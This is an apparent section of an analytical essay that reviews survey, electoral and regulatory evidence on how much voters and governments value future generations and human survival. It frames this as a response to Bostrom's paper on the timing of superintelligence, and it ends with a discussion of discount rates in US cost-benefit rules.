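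A country gets full marks for a birth rate of 1.8 children per woman, although a stable population needs roughly 2.1. The reasoning is that a gradual decline reduces environmental damage and leaves more resources for each person. At 1.8 children per woman, the population would fall by almost four-fifths over ten generations. Full marks make sense on the expected-population standard, which counts fewer people living better as an improvement, but on the impersonal standard the decline could be a huge loss. So even people trying to measure concern for future generations did not treat having fewer future people as bad in itself.

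### Caring less about future people and not caring about extinction

The critic is right that giving future people a low weight is very different from giving them none. If a trillion people could live in the future and each counted for one hundredth as much as a person alive today, together they would still outweigh everyone now alive. But this calculation works only if preventing someone from ever existing counts as a loss.

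Nuclear waste rules are evidence that governments care about future people's welfare, but not that they care about preventing extinction, as the critic assumes. Finnish engineers have to keep the imaginary village safe, but the rules give them no reason to want a village there. If humanity died out in 2100, nobody would receive a dose above the limit. A government could therefore sincerely want to protect future people from waste and still see no loss if everyone became infertile.

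Uncertainty also applies to extinction more than the critic suggests. Although we know what would happen to a country if everyone in it died, we don't know how likely a particular policy is to kill them. That likelihood is a large part of what people disagree about with superintelligence. A government that dreaded extinction might still do nothing because it thought the probability was tiny.

The prediction that politicians would be horrified by universal infertility is very plausible, but it is a guess about what they would say, not a record of anything they have done. Another commenter doubted that the public's concern is so strong and cited survey evidence on extinction. Even if the critic is right that politicians would be horrified, voters' wish for grandchildren could explain that horror as well as the impersonal standard could.

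The critic, who seems to have had something like the preference-inclusive standard in mind, objected that existing people "care about the future, and the future of humanity!" Bostrom accepts that they do, but when *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discusses caring about others, it covers only people who are now alive. He suggests that people's concerns for one another might roughly cancel out, because old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

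In *Full speed ahead!*, a critical essay on Bostrom's paper, Haggstrom replies that this analysis does not cover his own concern for future generations. There is also no obvious opposing concern to cancel it. A young person might want superintelligence sooner to save a dying grandparent, but it could not save ancestors who are already dead.

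## Why voters prefer policies that pay off sooner

Bostrom and his critic disagree about whether governments neglect the future because voters care too little about later people or because nobody can foresee what would help. Experiments can partly separate these explanations by offering people the same policy with its benefits arriving at different times. In experiments in the United States, Finland, Japan and the United Kingdom, people preferred to have the benefits sooner. They still seem to care about benefits that arrive after their own deaths. They probably prefer sooner benefits partly because they doubt that later ones will ever come, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

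### Impatience, inattention or doubt?

*Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports the first direct test. Participants read a short brief saying that Social Security was heading for financial trouble. It described a reform that would immediately raise the average worker's payroll taxes by $300 a year and cut the typical pensioner's benefits by the same amount, to avoid larger tax rises and benefit cuts later. Jacobs and Matthews randomly varied whether participants read that the trouble was 5, 10 or 40 years away.

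*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), an earlier version of the paper, gives results for the first 1,067 US citizens who took part. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the reform was about 0.45 when the trouble was 5 years away, 0.40 at 10 years and 0.35 at 40 years. This drop of 0.10 is about as large as the effect of having a college degree. About 59 percent of participants opposed the reform, so delay explains only a small part of its unpopularity.

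Jacobs and Matthews considered three reasons for the drop. People may be impatient, which is pure time preference applied to policy. They may give less attention to distant events, which are usually less vivid. Or they may doubt that the benefits will arrive.

To limit inattention, the researchers repeated the benefits several times in every version of the brief and kept a summary on the screen while people answered. Support still fell when the benefits were delayed, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. It may matter more outside an experiment, where voters aren't shown a summary.

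Jacobs and Matthews also tested whether people preferred shorter delays because they offered a better return. In the basic versions, the reform avoided equally large losses whatever the delay. Saving to avoid losses 40 years away earns about 2 percent a year, compared with about 15 percent when they are 5 years away, so even a perfectly patient person could prefer the shorter delay. Other participants read versions in which the later benefit was large enough to keep the return constant. The effect of delay did not shrink significantly, and the researchers concluded that people had ignored the rate of return. But their estimate is so imprecise that the lower return could still explain much of the effect.

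Doubt was harder to test, because telling some participants that experts agreed the plan would work barely changed how likely they thought it was to succeed. Jacobs and Matthews instead compared people who already differed in how much they trusted the government. Among those who thought it wasted a lot of tax money, willingness to pay for the reform fell by 18 points on a 100-point scale as the benefits moved from 5 to 40 years away. Delay made no detectable difference among those who thought it wasted less. Impatience alone is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably affect both groups.

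This is the best-known finding from the experiment, but in the 2008 version it rests on only 193 people. It also depends on just one of three questions about trust, the one about whether government wastes money. The other two, on whether officials are crooked and whether government serves a few big interests, showed no effect, and neither did a scale combining all three. Even for the waste question, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 6 percent of the time if trust had no effect. There is good reason to expect waste to matter most, because the reform only works if the government saves the money for decades. But researchers who try several measures are more likely to find one that fits by chance.

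The published article added a second round of participants and reached the same conclusion. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that impatience was an important cause, and they checked that trusting people hadn't simply skimmed the brief. According to the notes to *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, delay also mattered less when participants saw a dollar figure for the future benefit than when they read only that it would be "much larger". This fits the doubt explanation, because a vague promise is easier to doubt.

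People who trust the government may differ from other people in many ways, so these comparisons can't prove that trust itself makes people patient. In *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, Jacobs and Matthews (2017) avoided this problem by varying who would carry out a policy and under what rules. Support for long-term spending was higher when a more trusted institution was in charge and when the rules stopped politicians from diverting the money.

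If doubt is the main cause, the critic is right that voters care, but only partly right about what holds them back. Jacobs and Matthews found that voters doubted both whether long-term policies would work and whether later politicians would keep their promises. Better forecasts would help only with the first doubt.

### Does support drop at the end of a voter's own life?

Perhaps people prefer earlier benefits because they want to be alive to enjoy them. If so, support for a policy should fall sharply once its benefits would arrive after their deaths, and further delay should make little difference.

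Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of imaginary options with randomly chosen features. Each of the 2,405 respondents in the United Kingdom made eight choices between policies that would save British lives. The policies differed in area (such as healthcare or security), cost (£10 million to £500 million), number of lives saved (500 to 100,000) and delay before they paid off.

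Because the computer combines features at random, policies with a 10-year delay are on average just as cheap and effective as those with a 50-year delay. If people choose the 10-year policies more often, the delay must be the reason. If nobody cared about delay, policies would win about half the time whatever their delay.

Barnfield recruited about 800 people in each of three age groups, so that the same delay could end within a young person's likely lifespan but after an old person's. Some respondents saw the delay stated in years. Others read that the benefits would come within their lifetime, shortly after their death or long after it.

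People preferred earlier benefits. Among those aged 55 and over, policies that paid off in 50 years were 19 percentage points less likely to win than policies that paid off in 10, and policies that paid off in 100 years were 32 points less likely. But support did not fall especially sharply around the end of respondents' expected lifespans. The table compares the fall in support over the interval in which each group's expected lifespan ends with the fall between delays of 65 and 100 years, when most respondents would already be dead. It also gives the fall per year, because the intervals differ in length.

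| Age group | Interval in which expected lifespan ends | Fall in support (points) | Fall per year | Fall from 65 to 100 years (points) | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 50 to 65 years | 4 | 0.27 | 12 | 0.34 |
| 35–54 | 30 to 50 years | 7 | 0.35 | 10 | 0.29 |
| 55 and over | 10 to 30 years | 10 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.23 |

The oldest group comes closest to the selfish pattern, since its support fell fastest around the time its members would probably die. But its support fell almost as fast over the next 20 years, by another 9 points. The answers of people who read about their own lifetime fit Barnfield's conclusion a little less well. Their support dropped by 8 points if the benefits came shortly after their death, and by only 6 more if the benefits came long after it. That comparison is hard to interpret, because nobody told them how many years "shortly" or "long" meant.

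Barnfield later asked 1,995 of the same people how long they expected to live and whether they had children. Using these estimates instead of average lifespans didn't reveal a special drop in support for benefits arriving after people expected to die either. Parents discounted later benefits in much the same way as people without children, which is surprising if voters care about the future mainly for their own children's sake.

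The result is strong evidence against a selfish explanation, but it doesn't rule out the existing-people standard. Someone who cared equally about everyone now alive, and about nobody else, would still value benefits that came after their own death, because many younger people would still be around. Their support would fall gradually as fewer of the beneficiaries were people alive today, which closely resembles Barnfield's results. But they would see almost no value in saving lives in 100 years, when nearly everyone now alive will be dead, so they would almost never choose a policy with that delay over one that saved lives much sooner. Barnfield's respondents chose long-delayed policies far more often than that. Even those who scored lowest on impartial concern for others chose policies whose benefits came long after their own death about 41 percent of the time.

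The size of the benefit also mattered more than its timing. People much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the far future to saving 500 within their own lifetime. Respondents were told that all the lives were British, so the experiment can't show whether they would be as generous to future foreigners.

Barnfield suspects that doubt explains the steady decline, since every extra year gives a policy more time to fail, regardless of who is alive by then. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure doubt, and pure time preference would also produce a steady decline.

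### How much does delay matter?

Barnfield adapted the design from a Japanese experiment by Sparkman and colleagues, who found that support fell roughly in a straight line as the delay grew to 50 years. Christensen and Rapeli found a smaller effect in Finland. In 2019 they asked about 830 people to each make seven choices between policies on subjects such as health and immigration. Policies with benefits in 5 to 10 years were just as popular as those with benefits within 2 years. A delay of 20 to 30 years made a policy 3.7 percentage points less likely to be chosen, while a large tax increase made it about 19 points less likely.

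The Finnish effect may be smaller because Christensen and Rapeli also told people how likely each policy was to work. Respondents who know the odds have less reason to take a long delay as a sign that the policy will fail. If so, the small effect supports the explanation that voters prefer earlier benefits because they doubt later ones will arrive. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

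However, Finns who trusted politicians were not significantly more patient than those who didn't, which seems to contradict Jacobs and Matthews. The test was weak, because only 87 respondents counted as highly trusting. It also measured general trust in parliament, parties and politicians, which had no apparent effect in the American experiment either. The claim that trust in how governments use money makes people more patient still needs a proper replication.

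The usual measures of patience don't separate it from attitudes to risk. Someone who takes $100 today over $120 in a year may be impatient, or may doubt that the $120 will come. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* (Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) adapts a laboratory method for ordinary surveys. Participants divide a sum of money between an earlier and a later date, at several rates of return. Their choices help researchers estimate patience separately from the wish to spread money over time. Combining a measure like this with an experiment on policy delays would be a better test than any so far of whether voters are impatient or doubt that later benefits will come.

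There is also some evidence that people feel less empathy for another person's suffering if it lies in the future. Coleman and DeSteno (2024) found this in four experiments with 4,698 participants, reported in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*. Distrust of government is unlikely to explain this. But people can feel less distress about future suffering and still think it matters just as much, so the finding doesn't show that they would give it less weight in a policy choice.

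### What voters reward at elections

People give up nothing when they answer a survey, so they may not vote the way they answer. The best-known evidence is discouraging. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. They examined how each county's vote changed as its spending changed, after allowing for national swings.

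Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after disasters, but they found no detectable reward for spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, and they calculated that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

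Healy and Malhotra estimated that increasing disaster preparedness spending by 1 percent over two presidential terms reduced disaster damage in the next term by 0.105 percent. The extra spending cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent.

The benefits also last beyond one term. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the projects lose 6 percent of their effectiveness a year and that money could earn 4 percent elsewhere. Over a four-year term, these assumptions divide the value of the benefit by about 1.26 × 1.17, or 1.47. Adding up the benefits over all future terms gives

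$7.37 × (1/1.47 + 1/1.47² + 1/1.47³ + …) ≈ $15.

This is the source of the $15 estimate that Caney cites. It is an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra note that an additional dollar would probably achieve somewhat less if governments had already chosen the most urgent projects. But the true figure could be much lower and preparedness would still be very good value.

The paper's tests don't point to delay as the reason for the voting pattern, despite the word "myopic" in its title. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Relief for whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, won no detectable votes, although it also helps people soon after a disaster. Preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term didn't win votes either. The voters in these counties may have cared more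 about receiving money themselves than about how soon a policy paid off.

How much voters reward politicians for disaster relief may also depend on the country. *Money Isn't Everything*, a study of Brazil, found that receiving disaster aid did little to increase people's trust in politicians or change how they intended to vote. A possible reason is that Brazilians are less sure than people in 17 other countries in the Americas about who is responsible for disasters.

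### How patient people can produce short-sighted elections

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the idea that voters don't want preparedness. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent said the government should put preventing disasters ahead of relief, and 20 percent said the reverse. A smaller survey in 2023, after worries about Covid had faded, gave similar results.

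They then asked people about imaginary governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with more prevention spending and 1.5 with more relief spending.

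Gilens and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Bechtel and Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. In Healy and Malhotra's data, about 6 percent of federal spending on the two went to preparedness.

Voters have also usually approved disaster preparation when asked to vote on it directly. Gilens and colleagues found 11 general-election referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which American state legislatures asked voters to approve a measure devoted to preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all general-election referendums proposed by state legislatures over a similar period. Eleven is a small number, and some of the votes came just after a disaster. But voters were agreeing to real spending, including hundreds of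 millions of dollars for one measure in Texas.

People can therefore want prevention and still fail to reward it at elections, probably for several reasons. One is that they don't know about it. People can read about a policy in a survey or on a ballot paper, but a voter choosing a president may never have heard of a new flood wall. If the wall works, there may be no flood to bring it news coverage, whereas relief comes after a disaster, when people are already paying attention. Gilens and colleagues gave people the same information about prevention and relief, which may be why people rewarded the study's imaginary governors so well for prevention.

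Voters also have to judge everything a president has done with a single vote. In the three years before each election that Healy and Malhotra studied, preparedness spending came to less than $2 per person, excluding mostly terrorism-related grants to fire departments. Someone could strongly favour spending more on preparedness and still vote based on the economy.

Elections may also encourage voters to look backwards, which people seem to do worse than looking ahead. Prior, Alsharawy and Andrews gave people the same information about national conditions, randomly described as either past or future. People judging the past gave too much weight to the most recent conditions, while those judging the future gave much less extra weight to the near term, and often none. A voter who judges a president on the last few months may therefore be quite patient when asked about a plan for the next 40 years.

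Distrust of government is a less convincing explanation here than it was for pensions. In the survey by Gilens and colleagues, a clear majority of people with little trust in government still wanted to put prevention first, and respondents didn't find the risk of misspent money a very persuasive reason to prefer relief. Perhaps people find it easier to believe that a government will build a dam than that it will leave a pension fund alone for 40 years.

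All this makes short-sighted government weaker evidence that voters are indifferent to the future. Bostrom could be right that governments act as if they mainly serve living citizens, even if those citizens would vote for better policies when offered them. But disaster prevention mostly helps people who are already alive, so responses to Barnfield's hypothetical 100-year policies are better evidence of concern for people not yet conceived, although nobody had to pay for those policies.

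### What politicians think voters want

Politicians can only respond to what they believe voters want, and they may be wrong. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed American state legislators and citizens about disaster spending. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of their work, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. Gilens and colleagues report that this belief is mistaken and that legislators also give more weight to public support for relief than to support for prevention. Citizens in the same research thought their state should spend about six times as much as it did on both relief and prevention.

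Beliefs like these can affect policy. Barnfield cites a three-year study in which Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas found that politicians prioritise the short term if they believe citizens want them to. Mistaken beliefs about voters could also sustain themselves. Legislators who expect no credit for prevention have little reason to publicise it, so voters don't hear about it and don't reward it. The next election then seems to confirm what the legislators thought, and they may even be right about what wins votes under these conditions.

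Ordinary people also seem to underestimate how much others care about future generations. In two surveys of 1,000 American adults in total, which the researchers describe in The Conversation (2026), one group gave their own views about future generations and another guessed what the average American thinks. The first group cared substantially more than the second group guessed. A politician who makes the same mistake will therefore underestimate support for long-term policies, even without any pressure from lobbyists or the next election.

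## Whether people care that humanity continues

Someone can want future generations to live well without caring whether humanity continues. Most surveys about the future measure only concern for how well future people live, while much of the disagreement between Bostrom and his critic is about concern for whether they exist at all.

The impersonal standard and the expected-population standard differ only over whether it matters that later people exist. If two policies lead to the same number of people, the one under which people live better is better by both standards. The standards disagree only when the number of people changes, as it would if everyone became infertile.

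Barnfield's respondents often chose to save British lives a century from now, but that choice supports both standards equally. Researchers can only tell the standards apart by asking about people who might never exist.

### Concern for how later people live

*Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2026) reports a survey showing that Americans care more about future generations than other Americans think. Participants saw a list of the present generation and the next 50, each lasting 25 years, and marked those that deserve moral concern. According to Good Good Good's *New study*, a reprint of the researchers' summary, concern reached about 28 generations on average, or 700 years. Participants thought society should take about 16 generations into account and government about 17.

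These averages could hide a lot of disagreement. If half the participants marked all 50 generations and the other half marked six, the average would also be 28. Marking a generation also doesn't show how much a participant cares about its members. *Future generations hold the lowest moral standing* (2026) reports that people rank future generations even below marginalised groups alive today, including nonhuman ones. Both findings can be true if people think distant generations matter morally, but only a little.

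Americans in both parties also widely support institutions to protect future people, according to eight studies with 6,464 participants reported in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025). This support doesn't necessarily show that they care whether humanity continues, because an office can protect future people's interests without taking a position on how many of them there should be.

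Measuring how much weight people give to future lives has proved difficult. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1994 American study by Maureen Cropper and colleagues in which the typical respondent considered saving one life today as good as saving six in 25 years, or 45 in 100 years. Shane Frederick questioned this kind of result in 2003. He asked 401 people different versions of the question and got widely varying answers. In many versions, people showed no preference for the present generation.

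In one version, people chose between a programme that would save 300 lives in their own generation and one that would save 100 in each of their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. About 80 percent chose the second. If they had valued future lives as Cropper's typical respondent did, and a generation lasts 25 years, the second programme would have been worth at most 134 present lives (100 + 17 + 17), and they should have easily rejected it in favour of saving 300.

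Frederick's explanation is that each wording brings some considerations to mind and suppresses others. Asking about lives saved in 100 years encourages people to doubt whether the programme will work, while offering a choice between everything for us and equal shares for all encourages them to be fair.

In surveys totalling nearly 10,000 British adults, Graham and colleagues offered three health policies, each saving six million lives over three generations. When one option was an equal split, 54 percent chose it, and only 13 percent chose the policy that saved three million lives in their own generation, two million in the next and one million in the third. To try to remove the appeal of equal shares, the researchers then replaced the equal split with a policy that saved one, two and three million lives in those generations. That policy got 51 percent, against 23 percent for the one that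 saved three, two and one million. Answers about flood protection showed a similar but weaker preference.

So equality wasn't the only reason the equal split was popular. But the respondents averaged about 50 years old, so much of their children's generation, and some of their grandchildren's, was already alive. A person who cared only about existing people could have given the same answers.

Some evidence also casts doubt on whether people discount future lives because of time at all. *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, a working paper by Law, Amormino and colleagues, found that among 5,801 participants, how much less people care about socially distant others predicted their judgments about future generations better than how much less they value later rewards. Part of what looks like impatience may therefore be ordinary indifference to strangers.

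### Is extinction much worse than a catastrophe with survivors?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's that does involve people who might never exist. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or between 80 percent and everyone dying. Schubert and colleagues classified those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

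Which difference is greater depends on the standard. Let *P* be the number of people alive and *F* the number who would live later if humanity recovered. The first difference is 0.8*P* lives and the second is 0.2*P* + *F*, ignoring births lost during the recovery. If only living people count, the first difference is four times as large. If future lives count in full, the second is larger when *F* exceeds 0.6*P*, or about 5 billion people. At today's birth rate, that many people are born in less than forty years. Someone who judges the first difference greater must therefore expect a very short or unhappy future, give future people very little weight, or not have thought about them.

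The researchers gave different participants different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity would have a very long and much happier future if it survived. The table shows what percentage of the participants who gave the expected ranking judged extinction uniquely bad.

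| Version | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no prompt | 23 | 19 |
| Zebras die | 44 | 35 |
| People become sterile | 47 | 29 |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 |
| People die, with a utopian future for survivors | 77 | 67 |

The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries, so many people who answered without it had probably not considered the future at all. Schubert and colleagues also think sympathy for the victims keeps attention on the immediate deaths, which would explain why people answer differently about zebras. Still, half the British participants and most of the Americans chose the first difference even after the researchers told them what extinction would rule out.

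The utopian version produced clear majorities, but they are hard to interpret because it also told people that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the other versions did not mention. Some participants may have cared more about that loss than about the absence of trillions of happy lives.

The sterility version is closest to the infertility case that Bostrom's critic raised. Most participants ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome, as the critic would expect, but most of those who did said that going from no sterility to 80 percent was a bigger loss than going from 80 to 100 percent. This makes sense if they were thinking of individuals who want children, since the first step affects four times as many of them. It makes much less sense if they wanted humanity to continue, because humanity could still continue with 80 percent of people sterile.

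People who have made preventing extinction their main cause answer very differently. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 judged extinction uniquely bad without prompting. So the question seems to measure a real attitude, but these people are also the most likely to have already known Parfit's argument.

### Where extinction ranks among public priorities

Most people think human extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample about extinction within the next 100 years. In each sample, 66 to 70 percent called it bad, 7 to 9 percent called it good, and the rest said neither. Those who called it good may have had serious reasons. For example, Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses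 the argument that extinction might be desirable because of how humans treat animals.

The priority people give to preventing extinction depends on how researchers ask. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about it on its own, 63 percent agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

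People disagreed sharply about where to rank extinction, which the average doesn't show. If they had spread their rankings evenly over the eight places, the standard deviation would have been about 2.3. It was 2.7, the largest for any issue, so answers must have bunched towards the two ends. Many people seem to have ranked extinction near the top, and more near the bottom.

Ranking extinction low is poor evidence that people ignore future generations, because extinction would also kill everyone alive. The median American in these samples put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent. For a country of about 340 million people, that is 17 million expected deaths, or 170,000 a year, far more than die in car crashes and homicides combined. Someone who took the estimate seriously and cared only about Americans now alive would still have reason to rank extinction above law and order.

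People may not take such estimates very seriously. The median American said extinction would have to be 30 percent likely to deserve top priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40 percent. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them the same question about a threat to a city of one million. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but it didn't change how people divided resources between extinction and other problems. Teaching another group to multiply probabilities by consequences didn't change their priorities either. People probably don't calculate their priorities, so inferring a standard from their answers is risky.

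### Does an extra happy person make the world better?

Philosophers have often treated it as common sense that adding happy people to the world is neither good nor bad. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the public agrees.

In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, then rated how adding one extremely happy person would change it. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good, the average rating was 5.06. Adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.08, about as far below the midpoint as the happy person was above it. In a second experiment, participants rated adding a happy person to an empty world higher (5.64) than adding one to a world of 10 billion neutral people (4.74), but both scores were clearly above 4.

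This counts against the neutrality built into the expected-population standard, but people don't fully accept the impersonal standard either. Caviola and colleagues asked 402 people to choose between civilisations that were equally happy, lasted for millions of years and had plenty of planets to live on. In each pair, one civilisation had ten times the population of the other, which makes it ten times as good on the impersonal standard. People preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000, with an average score of 5.12, where 7 was a strong preference for the larger population. Their preference for 10 million over 1 million was weaker, at 4.33, and they slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion, at 3.71.

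The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million, roughly the population of Munich. Some people worried about crowding despite the extra planets, and the question didn't specify whether other humans lived elsewhere. But if the answers are informative, people want humanity to exist without wanting its population to be as large as possible.

*Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports a more direct test. People preferred a humanity that lasts 300,000 years with 1 million people alive at a time to one that lasts 300 years with 1 billion. The total number of people and their happiness were the same in both cases, so the two are equally good by the impersonal standard. People seem to value humanity's survival separately from the lives it contains, which is closer to the view that humanity has final value.

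All these scenarios are very artificial, and answers may change with the options offered. The economist and philosopher Stijn Bruers reviewed the work of Caviola and colleagues for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. He had only weak confidence in the finding that people reject neutrality, and he expected people to lean towards neutrality in some contexts, such as when it would help them avoid the repugnant conclusion. In an earlier American sample, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 out of 7, not far from neutral.

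### Why living people need successors

In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer separates two questions that these surveys tend to combine. One is whether new people are good because of what they do for us. The other is whether adding them would be good even if they did nothing for us. Scheffler's infertility argument concerns the first question, since it is about what we lose without successors.

Cancer research would lose its point in that scenario because it aims at results that the researchers may not live to see. Other activities, such as writing history or keeping up a religious tradition, are worthwhile partly because people pass them on to later generations.

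In Scheffler's asteroid case, you might be grieving only for friends and children whose lives it would cut short. In his infertility case, the only people missing are strangers who were never conceived, but Scheffler thought much of our work would still seem pointless. Most of us don't draw that conclusion from knowing that we and everyone we know will die. Scheffler inferred that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

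A government that accepts Scheffler's argument has a strong reason to prevent extinction even if it doesn't adopt the impersonal standard. The loss he describes falls on people already alive, and it doesn't grow with the number of future lives that extinction would prevent. A historian needs readers, but probably doesn't need humanity to last a million years instead of ten thousand. On the impersonal standard, with a steady population, the longer future would be a hundred times as valuable. The argument therefore supports the preference-inclusive standard.

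One could object that people who value humanity's future usually think it deserves to be valued, and would say so even if everyone else stopped caring. The historian's reason for thinking humanity should continue is not that historians want readers. If these people are right, the preference-inclusive standard counts their concern but leaves out the reason for it. This is a good objection to the standard as a moral theory, but it matters less for describing governments, which can respond to what voters want without deciding whether the voters are right.

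The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, that concern about extinction can rest on the past as well as the future. He draws on Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. About 10,000 generations have kept humanity going, and someone moved by that may feel a duty not to let it end with their own. This duty would hold even if future lives added no value to the world.

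Ord's point fits what people say fairly well. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the loss of all human progress was among the most strongly endorsed reasons why extinction would be bad, along with the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. Ord's point also explains why causing our own extinction might seem worse than being wiped out by an asteroid. But none of the five standards counts duties to the dead directly. A government could include them under the preference-inclusive standard if living voters feel them, although officials couldn't determine from the duty alone how much to spend on a small reduction in risk.

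### How much would people pay, and for which future?

The surveys don't answer that question about spending either. Coleman and colleagues asked what share of the world's income should be spent on reducing the risk of extinction, and the median answer was 11 percent. People thought the current share was 2 percent. Eleven percent would be more than $10 trillion a year, but the question was about everyone's money and didn't mention anything people would have to give up, so the answers don't show that respondents would accept higher taxes.

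It is also unclear how far into the future people were thinking. Coleman and colleagues asked about the next 100 years, and Schubert and colleagues described catastrophes that happen immediately. A 30-year-old's grandchildren may well be alive in 100 years, so someone who calls extinction in that period terrible may be thinking of their own family. Barnfield found that parents and childless people discount the future in much the same way, which suggests that family isn't the whole explanation. But he asked about saving lives, not about whether anyone would be born.

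Scheffler discussed Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. Audiences laugh because hardly anyone worries about the end of everything, even though it is far more certain than extinction this century. The preference for a humanity that lasts 300,000 years suggests that people do care about very distant times when a question asks them to compare possible futures, but they did not have to give up anything to express that preference. A better survey would ask people how much extra tax they would pay to prevent extinction in 2100, in 3000 and in 12000. If the amounts fell to almost nothing after the first date, voters would mostly be protecting their grandchildren.

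## How official cost-benefit rules count future and foreign people

Government analysts have to put a money value on harm to people in the distant future, which survey respondents rarely do. Before an American agency issues a major regulation, it must estimate the costs and benefits, following instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. These instructions cover whose losses to count and how much to discount later losses, so they are the closest thing to a written statement of how much future people and foreigners matter to the US government.

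Agencies don't always act on the results of cost-benefit analysis. Even John Graham, who headed OMB's regulatory office when it wrote the 2003 instructions, acknowledged in *Valuing the Future* (2007) that costs and benefits don't always determine regulatory decisions.

### How discounting works

Analysts convert a later loss into its present value, the sum today that they treat as equivalent to it. If a loss of *B* dollars arrives in *t* years and the discount rate is *r*, the present value is

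PV = *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

Suppose buried waste will cause $1 million of damage in 100 years. An agency that discounts at 2 percent a year divides that amount by 1.02^100, or about 7.2, and so counts the damage as about $138,000 today. At 3 percent the figure is about $52,000, and at 7 percent about $1,150. An agency that uses 7 percent would therefore refuse to spend $2,000 now to prevent the damage, while one that uses 2 percent would spend up to about $138,000.

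Until 2003, OMB generally told American agencies to use a discount rate of 7 percent. Its 2003 guidance, known as Circular A-4, asked for results at both 3 and 7 percent. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the Biden administration proposed a single default rate of 1.7 percent in April 2023 and settled on 2 percent that November. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that President Trump has since ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 version.

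The table shows what $1 million of damage is worth today at each rate. The last row uses the British Treasury's rates, which fall over time.

| Discount rate | Damage in 30 years | Damage in 100 years | Damage in 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | $131,000 | $1,150 | less than 1 cent |
| 3 percent | $412,000 | $52,000 | $141 |
| 2 percent | $552,000 | $138,000 | $2,630 |
| British falling rates | $356,000 | $51,000 | $1,400 |

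If damage of the same size occurs every year forever, damage after the first 50 years makes up 37 percent of the total present value at a 2 percent discount rate, but only 3 percent at 7 percent. An agency that uses 7 percent will therefore reach much the same answer as one that ignores damage after the first 50 years. This gives some support to Bostrom's claim that governments behave roughly as if they served current citizens, even when their analysts formally count everyone.

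### What goes into a rate

Officials can use a high discount rate even if they care as much about future people as about present ones. As John Graham explains, the 7 percent rate represents the average return on private investment before tax. At that return, $1,150 invested today would grow to about $1 million in 100 years. Spending $2,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years would then be a poor way to help the victims, since the government could instead invest $1,150 and leave them enough to cover the whole loss. This reasoning gives the victims' losses full weight and compares two ways of helping them.

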